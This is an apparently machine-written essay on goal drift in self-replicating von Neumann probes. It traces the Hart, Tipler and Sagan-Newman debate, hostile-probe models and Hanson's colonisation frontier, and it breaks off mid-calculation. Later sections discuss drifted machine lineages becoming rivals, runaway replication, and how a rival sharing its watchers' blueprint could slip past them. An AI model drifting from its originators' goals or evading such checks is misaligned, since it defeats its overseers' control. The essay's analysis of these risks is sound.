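# Goal drift in self-replicating probes, and whether it would deter a machine from expanding

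## How self-replicating probes would work, and how many generations a galaxy takes (1948 to 1980)

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, gathers raw material there, builds copies of itself and sends them on to further stars. Writers also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of a machine that copies itself in the late 1940s. Nobody has built such a probe. The idea is attractive because the originator, meaning the civilisation or machine that launches the first probe, has to build only a few spacecraft. The copies explore the rest of the galaxy using material they find on the way.

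The drawback is that the originator cannot supervise the expansion. A radio message to a probe 10,000 light years away takes 10,000 years to arrive, and by then the probe may have descendants much further out. Those descendants may come to pursue goals the originator never wanted. This change is called goal drift, whatever causes it. A rival is a descendant whose goals have drifted so far that it competes with its originator or attacks it. An artificial intelligence able to spread beyond its own star would have to weigh the chance of creating rivals. Would that chance be enough to keep it from expanding? If it expanded anyway, would its probes split into competing lineages, each consisting of all the descendants of one probe?

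### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann's September 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, started from a puzzle about complexity, not from spacecraft. A machine that builds another must in some way contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to act on that description. One would therefore expect machines to get simpler with each generation. Yet living things reproduce without getting simpler, and some have become more complicated over evolutionary time.

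To see how a machine could manage the same, he imagined one floating in a reservoir that holds an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld or cut. He set the design out more fully in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited for publication in 1966. It has four components:

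- A, a constructor. Given the description of any machine, it picks parts out of the reservoir and builds that machine.
- B, a copier. Given a description, it makes duplicates of the description and builds nothing else.
- C, a controller, which sets A and B working in the right order.
- φ, the description itself: a long chain of rigid parts in which the presence or absence of a side-piece stands for a one or a zero.

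Reproduction begins with the body A + B + C and a description of that body, φ(A + B + C). The controller has B turn the description into two copies. It then has A build a new A + B + C by following one copy, which A uses up. The controller attaches the other copy to the new body and releases them both. The offspring now has everything its parent started with. The parent has lost its own description, but Burks noted that it would keep one if B made three copies instead of two. A probe meant to send out more than one descendant would need the third copy.

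The machine uses the description in two ways. A reads it as instructions, while B copies it as a string of marks without regard to their meaning. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that this double use avoids an infinite regress, in which the description would have to include a description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on. A description is also easier to copy than the machine, because a copier can go along a chain piece by piece, whereas a machine's parts connect in every direction and it is hard to keep track of which ones have been copied. Cells work in a similar way. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that they translate genes into proteins and separately duplicate the DNA, and that von Neumann had his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

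Von Neumann then added another component, D, which can be any machine that plays no part in reproduction. In a probe, D would be the engine, the instruments, and whatever stores the probe's goals and makes its decisions. With D in place, he asked what a random change to a single element would do.

A change to the working body of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing. If the change is in the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the machine produces a sterile offspring. If it is in the part that covers D, the offspring has an altered D and working copying machinery, so every later descendant inherits the alteration. Damage to the body of D is not inherited. A probe with a broken instrument still builds offspring with sound ones, because A works from the description and not from the probe's current state. Rocha states the general rule that changes to the description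 pass to offspring and changes to the machine do not. The exception is a copier that is damaged but still running, which may write a faulty description that later descendants inherit.

D is the part of von Neumann's scheme most open to goal drift. Errors in the copying machinery tend to disappear, because a line that carries them dies out. Errors in D don't end the line in this way, so if a probe's goals are stored there, the scheme would pass altered goals on intact. This does not show that rivals would be common. Von Neumann thought a random change would most probably be lethal, and random damage to a store of goals seems more likely to leave a useless probe than one that competently pursues a different end. Neither lecture gives a rate for such errors, but von Neumann did propose a threshold. Below some minimum size, which he guessed at millions of parts, machines can only build simpler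 machines; above it, their descendants can keep their complexity or add to it. An interstellar probe with its own factory would presumably be well above that size.

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The astronomers' interest in probes grew out of the Fermi paradox, the conflict between arguments that other civilisations should have reached us and the absence of any sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi did not make the argument now named after him. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, he asked some colleagues over lunch "Where is everybody?" and supposed that interstellar travel might not be feasible or that travellers had never found the Earth.

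The astronomer Michael Hart made the stronger claim that nobody is out there. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) began with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four kinds: space travel might be infeasible, extraterrestrials might have chosen not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have visited and left.

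He addressed the question of time with a short calculation. Suppose a civilisation sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, which for us all lie within 20 light years, and each colony later sends expeditions of its own. At a tenth of the speed of light and without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a civilisation would have had ample time to get here unless it set out within the last 2 million years.

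Hart wrote about colonists, and in 1980 Frank Tipler proposed putting von Neumann's self-replicating machine on the spacecraft instead. Later estimates are mostly longer than Hart's. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, compiles estimates ranging from 4 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes to fill the galaxy. Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007) gives the same range, credits it to Tipler alone and attributes the spread to the probes' speed. Slower probes would take longer. The website Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright in which a wave of probes travelling at about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft reaches every star within 2 billion years, which is still a fraction of the galaxy's age.

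Hart's reply to the idea that other civilisations chose not to come matters more here than his timetable, because fear of creating rivals would be one reason for that choice. He imagined a species near the star Vega that cared only for spiritual contemplation. That might explain why it stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but its descendants a thousand years later might feel differently, and it would explain nothing about the species around other stars. A motive can explain why we see nobody only if it holds for every civilisation at every time. This is a serious objection to using fear of rivals as the explanation. It has much less force against a forecast about one particular machine, which could fear its own descendants whatever anyone else was doing.

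### Counting the generations

A generation is one round of copying, and a probe's generation number is the number of copying steps between it and the first probe. The counts below are estimates calculated from published or round-number assumptions.

Wiley assumes one copying event per star, which makes about 100 billion copies, to within a factor of ten. If every probe makes two copies and none are wasted, each generation is twice as large as the last. The 36th has about 69 billion probes and the 37th about 137 billion, so 37 generations would be enough. If each probe made a hundred copies, only six generations would be needed.

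These small numbers are impossible for any realistic probe because the hops would be too long. To cross 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy, in 37 hops, a probe lineage would have to average about 2,700 light years per hop. With hops of 5 light years, 37 generations would take it only 185 light years from home. Long before the doubling is complete, all the nearby stars are taken, and only the probes at the edge can reach new ones. From then on, the number of generations depends on the length of each hop. A lineage that crosses the whole galaxy 5 light years at a time takes 20,000 generations. An originator near the centre would need about half as many, and a lineage that wandered would need more.

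Published schemes fall in between. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) proposes a way to explore every star system in the galaxy. Its first hops are 10 to 20 light years, because resources at home may limit how many probes one system can launch, and later hops are about 100 light years, once the colonies have factories. At one per cent of the speed of light, a 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years and building the next probes takes another 1,000, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of probe speed. With 5-light-year hops, building would take twice as long as flying, and the frontier would move at a third of probe speed. So, at least on those assumptions, an originator can have fewer generations without slowing the expansion.

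The length of the chain of copies matters because changes accumulate along it. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a new change that nobody corrects and that later copies inherit. That error rate is far higher than any engineer would accept, but it makes the effect easy to see.

| Assumption | Generations in the longest lineage | Chance that the last probe's blueprint is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect doubling, no waste | 37 | 96% |
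| Hops of 100 light years | 1,000 | 37% |
| Hops of 20 light years | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| Hops of 5 light years | 20,000 | about 2 in a billion |

If one copy in a billion goes wrong, a lineage of 20,000 generations has about one chance in 50,000 of carrying any change. But 100 billion copies would still include about 100 faulty ones, each able to pass its fault on. An originator that cares what most of its descendants are doing should consider the length of the chain. If it fears even a single rival, it should consider the total number of copies, which no choice of hop length reduces. Most of the hundred faults would presumably be harmless or fatal to their carriers, so 100 is an upper limit on the number of rivals that come from miscopying.

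### How a descendant can come to differ

These numbers apply most directly to changes caused by copying errors in the blueprint. Error correction, which stores information with enough redundancy to detect and repair damage, is designed to handle such errors.

A probe's machinery can fail even if its blueprint stays perfect. Von Neumann's machines took finished parts from a reservoir, and he admitted that treating parts as given left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. A real probe would have to make its parts from rock and ice with tools of limited precision. Any errors in those tools would carry over to the tools they make and grow with each generation. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors can run away in any self-replicating system whose components have finite accuracy, and calls the end state an error catastrophe.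 These faults are inherited through the tools rather than the blueprint. They are unlikely to produce a rival to the originator, because a lineage that builds less and less accurately will eventually stop replicating, and its mission will gradually end.

Goals can also change with no fault in either the blueprint or the machinery. A probe that runs a mining operation alone for centuries has to learn, and what it learns may alter what it pursues. It may also keep its instructions word for word but come to interpret them differently. In Rocha's example, if "lion" came to mean "chair", the same sentence would send people to sit on lions. Comparing the probe's blueprint with the original would not reveal the change, because the two would match.

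This kind of change depends on the years elapsed rather than the number of copies made, and a galaxy-wide expansion allows millions of years for it. Wiley includes something similar in a simulation of spreading colonies. Each colony is either inclined to colonise further or not, and may switch with a small probability at each step. He justifies this by saying that societies evolve and their values shift. In his runs the switching helps expansion, because colonies at the frontier that had lost interest sometimes start again. It is less clear whether a learned change would outlive the probe that learned it. In von Neumann's scheme, offspring are built from the description and so start with the original goals. The change would pass on only if the parent rewrote the description, or taught or commanded its offspring after building them. A probe clever enough to rethink its goals could probably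 do any of these.

### Deterrence and fragmentation

The deterrence hypothesis is that fear of creating rivals would keep an originator from launching self-replicating probes, or lead it to limit them. Wiley discusses a version of this called "voluntary refrainment". The fragmentation hypothesis is that the probes would expand anyway and split into lineages with different goals. Wiley also discusses a version of this, in which mutated probes attack the others.

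Deterrence and fragmentation both require that drift be hard to prevent. If blueprints, tools and goals all stayed faithful across 20,000 generations, the originator would have no drift to fear and its probes would have no reason to divide. Deterrence depends on what the originator believes before launch and how much it minds the risk, so an originator that greatly overestimated the risk would still stay at home. Fragmentation depends on what the probes actually do once they are out of reach, whether or not anybody foresaw it. Deterrence would therefore mean no expansion, while fragmentation would produce a galaxy full of probes that work for different ends.

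## Tipler's probes and the case for never launching them (1980 to 1983)

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, made his case for machines instead of Hart's colonists in three articles in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980 and 1981. He condensed it in a guest comment for *Physics Today*, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981). His critics replied that a sensible civilisation would be afraid to build such machines. This reply is the earliest form of the deterrence hypothesis.

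### Tipler's argument

Tipler assumed that any species able to communicate between the stars would have rockets about as good as ours and much better computers. It would eventually build a self-replicating machine with roughly human intelligence. If even one species launched such machines, they would reach every star in the galaxy within a small fraction of the galaxy's lifetime. We see no probes here, so Tipler concluded that no such species had ever arisen.

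Much of the early criticism was about money. Frank Drake, the astronomer who devised the standard equation for estimating the number of communicating civilisations, calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century. Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, replied that his plan was far more modest. A probe with a 1,000-ton payload would travel at 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and brake by rocket in the outer part of the target system. It would mine asteroids and comets, which he expected to find around every star, and would never land on a planet. Using the price of petrol, he estimated the cost at 3 to 30 billion dollars. At that speed, a trip of 5 light years would take 50,000 years.

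If Tipler was right about the cost, expense would stop few civilisations from launching probes, and those that held back would need another reason. John Willburn, a reader who wrote to *Physics Today*, pointed out that Tipler's argument concerns only civilisations that want to use probes. If a civilisation could build them but chose not to, we would see no probes from it, just as if it had never existed.

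Tipler saw that a probe might mutate. Wiley reports that he conceded the danger of unintended behaviour and reproduction, but answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can foresee the problem and build in restrictions so basic that any mutated probe is stillborn. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from the whole blueprint, and it almost always changes if any part of the blueprint does. A parent probe would compute it for each new copy and would not switch on any copy whose checksum did not match.

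In von Neumann's scheme, a probe can still reproduce despite errors in D, where its goals might be stored. Tipler's restriction would make those errors fatal, so a mutant with altered goals would be no more dangerous than one with a broken constructor. The reliability of such a check depends on error correction, but even a perfect check only compares a copy with its source. If a probe has deliberately rewritten its own blueprint, the copy will match the rewritten version and pass.

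### The letters in *Physics Today*

*Physics Today* printed the replies to Tipler in March 1982. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Preuss and Bolin thanked him for challenging an assumption that had received strikingly little criticism. Most of the other correspondents disagreed with him, and three letters raised the possibility that the machines would go wrong.

Eric Jones and Barham Smith, of the Los Alamos laboratory, asked in passing how anyone could guarantee that the machines "wouldn't turn on us", but their main objection was that people would rather go themselves. In their simulations, human migrants filled the galaxy within 100 million years. Human migration would not remove the risk of drift, since the migrants' descendants would also change. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), a digest of the exchange, included one correspondent's remark that man is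 a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a taste for exploration, and has already invaded the Earth.

Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj thought the probes would turn on each other, because to a machine that needs refined metal, another machine is a richer and more convenient source than an asteroid. The designers would have to give every probe a way to recognise its siblings and leave them alone. The Nadjs expected this code to fail eventually, because error-free copying would take infinite energy. That doesn't show the code would fail in practice, since copying only has to be reliable enough that a failure is unlikely in the number of copies actually made. Still, the Nadjs had outlined the fragmentation hypothesis, in which lineages begin as one family and end as competitors.

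Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, and a science fiction writer, stated the fear most fully. He argued that no template can guarantee faithful reproduction and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines as they travelled. He said that their motives could change, that they could compete with the home world for the raw materials of other solar systems if it ever tried to expand, or that one could become deranged, return home and try to destroy the planet's biosphere.

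Benford thought some societies might still launch probes, but would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly 1,000 light years. He suggested that the galaxy might hold thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" without much overlap. This is consistent with the galaxy's size, since a disc 100,000 light years across has the area of about 2,500 circles with a radius of 1,000 light years. The limit would also reduce the number of times a blueprint is copied. With hops of 20 light years, a probe at the boundary is 50 generations from the first one. If one copy in a thousand picks up a lasting change, as in the earlier illustration, that probe has a 95 per cent chance of carrying an unchanged blueprint, compared with 0.7 per cent for a probe that has crossed the galaxy in hops of the same length. However, the instruction to stay within the boundary could itself be changed by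 a copying error.

Tipler needed civilisations that would start projects whose results were thousands of years away. Benford doubted there were many, but he also thought that any society capable of planning so far ahead would think through what its machines might become. If so, the societies able to launch probes would tend to be cautious about doing it.

### Sagan and Newman

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, published in the same journal as Tipler's articles. The space engineer Alex Ellery recalls in *The prospect of von neumann probes* that the exchange became a famous controversy. He came to it in the 1990s as a staunch supporter of Sagan but has since changed sides.

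According to Wiley, Sagan and Newman feared that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out the home world, or might free them from any reasonable limit on reproduction, so that they converted matter into more probes until nothing was left. Centauri Dreams adds that they saw the machines as a danger to their makers and to every species the probes met. They therefore held that a wise civilisation would never build them. Sagan also seems to have thought that an advanced civilisation would stop such machines from expanding through the galaxy, according to a letter to The New York Review of Books that defends exploration by intelligent machines.

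Sagan and Newman expected every civilisation to adopt this policy. As Centauri Dreams summarises their reasoning, any civilisation that acquires the technology works out that using it would be suicidal. Sagan and Newman could therefore accept Tipler's claim that the probes are absent but reject his conclusion that their builders are too.

The runaway case is the stronger of their two fears, because it needs only a small change. Von Neumann thought most random changes would be lethal, so few would produce a probe able to attack its makers. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, likewise expects a mutation to end in "abject failure". But a probe meant to make two copies and stop can already do everything needed to make a billion, so it would only have to lose the instruction to stop.

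Starting from Tipler's payload of 1,000 tons, 53 doublings would use up our asteroid belt if every copy went on copying. This uses Ellery's figure for the belt's mass, about a thousandth of the Earth's. Ellery thinks that replication would take a few years at most. At three years a doubling, using up the belt would take about 160 years, if supplies of energy and ore kept pace.

Ellery doesn't accept that the instruction could be lost so easily. He argues that a machine can exceed its programming only if it can inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs, and that designers can withhold those abilities or put the controls in memory that cannot be rewritten. This seems right for a machine that would have to invent a means of unlimited copying. It is less convincing for a general-purpose factory with a counter attached, where a fault in the counter is enough to remove the limit.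 Designers could make the factory unable to run without a working counter, which would apply Tipler's idea of stillbirth to the number of copies.

Sagan and Newman also had to assume a high rate of reproduction to show that the probes would have consumed a noticeable part of the galaxy. Centauri Dreams notes that they chose a much higher rate than Tipler had. Tipler's probes were explorers that made enough copies to reach the next stars. Sagan and Newman described a failure of his scheme, so their case depends on how likely that failure is.

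### Cells and probes

Wiley estimates that likelihood by comparing probes with human cells. Filling the galaxy would take 100 billion (10¹¹) replications, while a human body goes through roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. Each division could start a cancer, yet many people never have a malignancy, and evolution achieved this without planning. Wiley concludes that even with no engineering at all, the risk of a cancer among the probes of an entire galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk. If a person's lifetime risk were 40 per cent, the galaxy's would be 4 in a million.

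The comparison is a useful answer to the intuition that 100 billion copies must be too many to control. But it assumes that a probe's replication is as well protected as a cell's division, and only some of a cell's protections carry over. Blueprint repair carries over, and so does apoptosis, in which a damaged cell destroys itself, which is close to what Tipler proposed. Other defences depend on the rest of the body. Immune cells kill some abnormal cells, neighbouring cells restrain growth, and a tumour has to obtain a blood supply. A probe that goes wrong 5 light years from the nearest sound one faces no equivalent defences. If the body's defences stop all but one in 100,000 of the cells that would otherwise become cancers, Wiley's whole margin disappears. Nobody in this exchange gave a figure for that fraction.

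The cells of a body also depend on its survival. A cancer that kills its host dies too, and bodies that suppress cancers leave more offspring, so evolution has had a very long time to improve the defences. Probes in different star systems could survive without each other, so a runaway lineage could ruin one system and flourish in the next, and no larger organism's survival would have selected for good behaviour. Engineers would have only one attempt to design, in advance, the kind of defences that bodies evolved by trial and error.

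Wiley's figure of 10¹¹ also covers only the first filling of the galaxy, and machines wear out. If each probe had to be replaced every thousand years, the number of replications would equal the number of cell divisions after 100 million years. Probes can also be damaged between copies. A cell lives for days or years between divisions, whereas one of Tipler's slow probes would spend 50,000 years exposed to Benford's cosmic rays before making its first copy. None of this shows that the risk is high, and Wiley may be right to expect real engineering to beat biology by many orders of magnitude. But the comparison with cells can't show that the risk is low without evidence about the engineering itself.

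His other reply is that Sagan and Newman underestimate the probes' intelligence because of "biological bias", an unconscious belief that computers must lack the richness of human thought. He says they were picturing a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly adds replication to a simple machine, while Tipler's side was picturing a brilliant probe that could see when one of its offspring was harmfully abnormal. Wiley argues that if we can't imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans turning into a cancer as they explored the galaxy, we should not imagine it of probes either.

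This argument works well against mindless reproduction but badly against goal drift, because it is easy to imagine brilliant humans who settle far apart and come to want different things. Wiley's own simulation of spreading colonies, described earlier, lets the colonies' values shift over time. Intelligence helps a parent notice that a child differs from it, but it does not show the parent whether its own goals still match those of an ancestor a thousand generations back. A clever probe with altered goals would also be a more capable rival than a stupid one.

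### One exception is enough

Hart's objection to explanations based on motive holds here too, since a single civilisation that ignored the danger would break the silence. The scientist and novelist David Brin called this the principle of non-exclusiveness, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*. Ellery lists reasons to send probes, including scouting ahead of migration, getting there first and insurance against disaster at home. The only reason he finds not to send them is indifference to gaining information, which every civilisation would have to share. He leaves out fear of the probes, which he dismisses because the technology is too useful, but every civilisation would have to share that fear too for it to explain the silence.

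Suppose 1,000 civilisations become able to launch probes, and each refrains with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Civilisations able to launch | All refrain, if each does so with probability 0.99 | All refrain, if each does so with probability 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
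| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 100,000 | effectively zero | 0.005% |

Wiley assumes that at least 100,000 societies have arisen in the galaxy's history, counting colonies separately, so on his numbers even 99.99 per cent reliability would fall far short. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan adds that civilisations are not unified, so a company, a sect or a breakaway colony may build a probe even if a government renounces them. If each of the 1,000 civilisations contained ten groups able to launch, the table's 1,000 would become 10,000. A reader of Centauri Dreams offered nuclear weapons as a precedent, since several countries built them even though everyone knew they could be suicidal.

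The calculation treats the decisions as independent, which Sagan and Newman would deny. On their view civilisations refrain for the same reason, and if that reason is obvious to anyone able to build a probe, they might all refrain. Benford's point about foresight supports this. But the correlation would have to be almost perfect, and the danger is not that obvious. Tipler understood it and thought engineering could deal with it. Since two informed people on one planet disagreed, it is hard to see why a thousand species would all agree.

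The same probability of 0.99 could not explain an empty galaxy, but it would make the deterrence hypothesis very probably right as a forecast about a single machine.

### Survival and goals

The debate of the early 1980s supplies no such probability for a machine. Every originator in it is a biological species that mainly fears its own destruction. Sagan and Newman's civilisation would suffer little harm from a lineage that drifted into some strange pursuit on the far side of the galaxy and never came back, as long as its consumption stayed limited. Benford's worry about competition for raw materials comes closest to a concern with what the descendants do out there, but even he raised it because the home world might want those materials later.

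An artificial intelligence that wanted the galaxy used for a particular purpose would lose something as soon as a lineage of probes began using its share for a different one, even if that lineage never threatened it. But it might accept its own destruction if its faithful descendants carried on the work. So it could care more than a biological species about drift that posed no threat to it, and less about the attack on the home world that Sagan and Newman had in mind.

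A machine civilisation would also give up more by refraining. A biological species can explore without self-replicating probes. Morris Jones, quoted in Seed Daily, notes that ordinary robot probes need less technology and that radio and laser signals are a cheaper way to send messages. Such a species can also send its own people, as Jones and Smith expected ours to do. Wiley observes that exploring and colonising are the same thing for a fully computerised civilisation, because the machines that travel are its population. If its ships also have to build their successors on arrival, as in his scenario, giving up self-replicating probes would mean giving up expansion altogether.

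## Hostile probes, the cost of suppressing rivals, and which lineages would win (1983 to 2014)

An originator that wants to spread through the galaxy but fears its own descendants might launch its probes anyway and arm some of them to destroy any whose goals drift. Tipler and his critics never worked out what that would involve. The closest work is the literature on hostile probes, which writers and astronomers developed to explain why we have detected no other civilizations.

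### Built to kill, or killers by accident

The idea of hostile probes began in fiction. In January 1963 the American writer Fred Saberhagen published the first of his stories about berserkers, self-replicating machines that cross the galaxy destroying all life. A species known only as the Builders had made them as a weapon against its enemy, the Red Race. The berserkers wiped out the Red Race and, shortly afterwards, the Builders. The Builders may have failed to exempt themselves as targets, or a malfunction may have removed the exemption.

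Twenty years later, in *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) treated berserkers as a serious hypothesis. He tested the explanations for the absence of visitors and signals against his principle of non-exclusiveness. Most explanations based on motive fail because a single exception is enough to break them, but hostile probes pass because they would destroy the exceptions. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the article, supposes that one species in 10,000 is xenophobic. The hypothesis does not require even that many, since the probes multiply and a single launch could destroy every later species soon after it discovered radio.

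Science Frontiers quotes Brin's conclusion that only two hypotheses were wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness. One was deadly probes. The other, which he called "ecological holocaust", was that waves of settlers use up one world after another and their settlements die out behind the advancing edge.

Brin's popular essay *Xenology* gives hostile probes two possible origins. A civilisation might release them by accident, or, in a variant Brin credits to Benford, a paranoid species might send them out deliberately to bomb the source of any new radio traffic. Only the accidental kind is a rival in the sense used here, because Benford's probes do what their originator wanted and so have not drifted. If they existed, they would be evidence against the deterrence hypothesis, because somebody would have launched them, but they would not be evidence about fragmentation.

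A random change is unlikely to turn a peaceful explorer into a competent killer, which needs weapons, tactics and some reason to use them. An armed probe already has the weapons and tactics. If a malfunction made Saberhagen's berserkers attack the Builders, it only had to delete one exemption from their list of targets. Arming probes to suppress rivals would therefore make the worst kind of rival more likely to arise by accident. According to the lecturer's summary, Brin listed possible mutation during replication among the reasons a species might be cautious about sending any probes.

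### How many watchers it takes

For a long time nobody put numbers on the hypothesis. The physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2005 that evolution may have favoured species that stay inconspicuous, so that many aliens are hiding from each other. *On Berserkers*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected that Kent had not shown any particular version of the scenario to be coherent.

Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, applied game theory to the deadly probes scenario in *Hunters in the dark* (2013), a conference poster. Hidden hunters can keep a galaxy quiet only if they notice newcomers, can destroy them, avoid giving themselves away, and keep doing all this for billions of years. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a newcomer may expand faster than the hunters can respond, or the hunters may start fighting each other.

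The calculation that matters most for an originator is how many hunters it takes to let nothing through. Call a waiting hunter a watcher, and suppose that watchers are scattered at random with an average density ρ. If a watcher notices any probe within a distance r, the number of watchers able to notice a given probe is on average ρ times the volume of a sphere of radius r, which is (4/3)πr³. When objects are scattered at random with an average of m per sphere, the chance that a particular sphere is empty is e to the power −m. A probe that has to run several such risks escapes only if every sphere is empty, so the values of m add up. If N probes set out, the expected number of escapes is N times the chance of one escape. It falls below one when the total exceeds ln N, the natural logarithm of N, which gives Sandberg and Armstrong's condition:

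ρ > (3/4π) × ln N ÷ (r₁³ + r₂³ + …)

They considered 4 billion launched probes, for which ln N is about 22.1. With a detection radius of 50 astronomical units (AU), somewhat beyond the orbit of Neptune, the condition requires about 7.4 watchers in every sphere of that size. This figure assumes three equal terms in the sum, one for each occasion on which watchers could notice a probe. With a detection radius of one parsec (3.26 light years), about 1.8 watchers per cubic parsec are enough. But if it takes many watchers to deal with one probe, the figure rises to about 63,000 per system.

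The number of probes has little effect on how many watchers are needed. Going from 4 billion launches to 100 billion, one for every star, raises the requirement from 7.4 watchers per sphere to 8.4. The condition allows one escape on average, but cutting that to one chance in a thousand takes only 2.3 more watchers per sphere. The detection radius matters far more because it enters as a cube, so halving it requires eight times as many watchers. Watchers that can detect a probe only within 50 AU would have to number more than 100 billion per cubic parsec if spread evenly through space, so they are useful only around stars, where a probe has to stop for material.

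Sandberg and Armstrong also simulated competing hunters, which separated into territories with empty borders between them. Presumably a probe near a border is within reach of both sides, so neither can keep probes there. They concluded that hostile probes able to destroy other civilisations would very probably have reached us by now, even if they replicated slowly. That is evidence against the galaxy already being guarded, but it doesn't affect the resources needed to set up a guard in an empty one.

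### Policing one's own descendants

Sandberg and Armstrong modelled rival species, not copies that had drifted from a common blueprint. Using their numbers to estimate what an originator would need to control its own descendants is an inference, but the geometry is the same, because in both cases probes set out from some starting point and the originator wants none to escape.

The watchers would need little material. At Tipler's 1,000 tons per probe, 63,000 of them would have a mass of 63 million tons, less than a ten-billionth of the mass of our asteroid belt. Building them would not take long either. Sixteen doublings turn one machine into 65,536, which would take 48 years at three years per doubling, the rate used earlier for Ellery's probes.

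The extra copying is a bigger problem, because every watcher is itself a descendant and could be faulty. At 7.4 watchers per system, 100 billion systems would need 740 billion, several times as many machines as it takes to visit every star once. At 63,000 per system, the total is 6.3 × 10¹⁵, which would use up almost all the margin in Wiley's comparison between probes and cells. At the earlier illustrative rate of one faulty copy in a billion, the smaller guard would contain about 740 faulty watchers and the larger about 6.3 million. Most faults would do nothing or disable the watcher, but every faulty watcher would be armed.

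Drifted probes are also harder to recognize than alien ones. Sandberg and Armstrong's hunters can treat any unfamiliar probe as an enemy, but a police force has to pick out the rare drifted probe from billions of faithful ones of the same design, and the difference may show only in what the probe does centuries later. A force that destroys probes on suspicion will destroy faithful ones too, but if it waits for proof, the rival may already have sent out copies.

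The formula also assumes that watchers fail independently, so a probe that slips past one still has to get past the next. But a rival descended from the same blueprint could know what the watchers look for and how far they can see. If it found a way past one, it could probably get past them all, and adding more would not help. The originator, for its part, controls the start of the expansion and can put watchers at every place where copying happens. Eight watchers looking over a probe factory would do more good than eight scattered at random around the system. Even so, the formula probably understates what it would take to stop an intelligent rival.

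### Hanson's frontier

If an originator doesn't provide a guard, or the guard fails, the outcome depends on which lineages spread. Brin guessed in *Xenology* that settlers who look after their worlds cannot make those who travel further do the same, and that "a nucleus of selfishness is likely to expand more rapidly". The economist Robin Hanson later turned this idea into a model.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines "seeds" that land at "oases", such as stars, and grow colonies that send out more seeds. He assumes that the colonies act independently, that their values are diverse or can mutate, and that nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. He looks for the strategies that survive at the leading edge of colonization after a very long time.

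Growth from one generation to the next is G = R/(CA), where R is the wealth a colony has built up by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were 2 at the leading edge, every colony there would found two more. Some colony could then launch earlier or aim further, accept a lower G, and still have descendants, which would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until colonies have no surplus left to trade for speed. At a stable leading edge G equals 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony sends out founds a new colony.

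Several of Hanson's other results follow from how many resources speed requires. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, doubling a seed's hardness (its ability to survive hazards) raises its chance of surviving a trip to the square root of what it was. If one plain seed in a trillion would survive, doubling the hardness raises that to one in a million, and doubling it again raises it to one in a thousand. Colonists at the edge would give up almost any amount of resources for such improvements. In a steady wave, they also stay at an oasis while it is growing fast and leave when growth slows. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

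Selection makes colonists behave like this whatever the first of them wanted. A lineage that spends a fifth of its wealth on art, research or contentment has less to spend on seeds, and it falls behind. In Hanson's model goal drift would therefore have a direction. Random errors produce lineages with all sorts of aims, but the faster ones take most of the empty territory. A large change of values can also start a slower wave, which passes through the same region and uses what the first wave left. Hanson calculated that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half of its volume. (The cube of 0.79 is 0.49.)

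### How much a faster rival gains

Hanson described what happens after a very long time, but the galaxy is finite, so it matters how quickly a faster lineage takes over. A rough calculation treats the galaxy as a flat disc 50,000 light years in radius with the originator at its centre. It assumes that a rival lineage appears at one point on the expanding frontier and that neither side can take a system the other occupies.

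The rival's colonies have to spread outwards as fast as their neighbours, and can use any extra speed to spread sideways along the frontier. If the rival is faster by a fraction a, the ratio of its sideways speed to the frontier's speed is √((1 + a)² − 1). A 1 per cent advantage gives a sideways speed of 14 per cent of the frontier's speed. Because the frontier keeps getting longer, the angle the rival gains on each side is this ratio multiplied by ln(R/r), where r is the distance from the centre at which the rival appeared and R is the radius of the disc.

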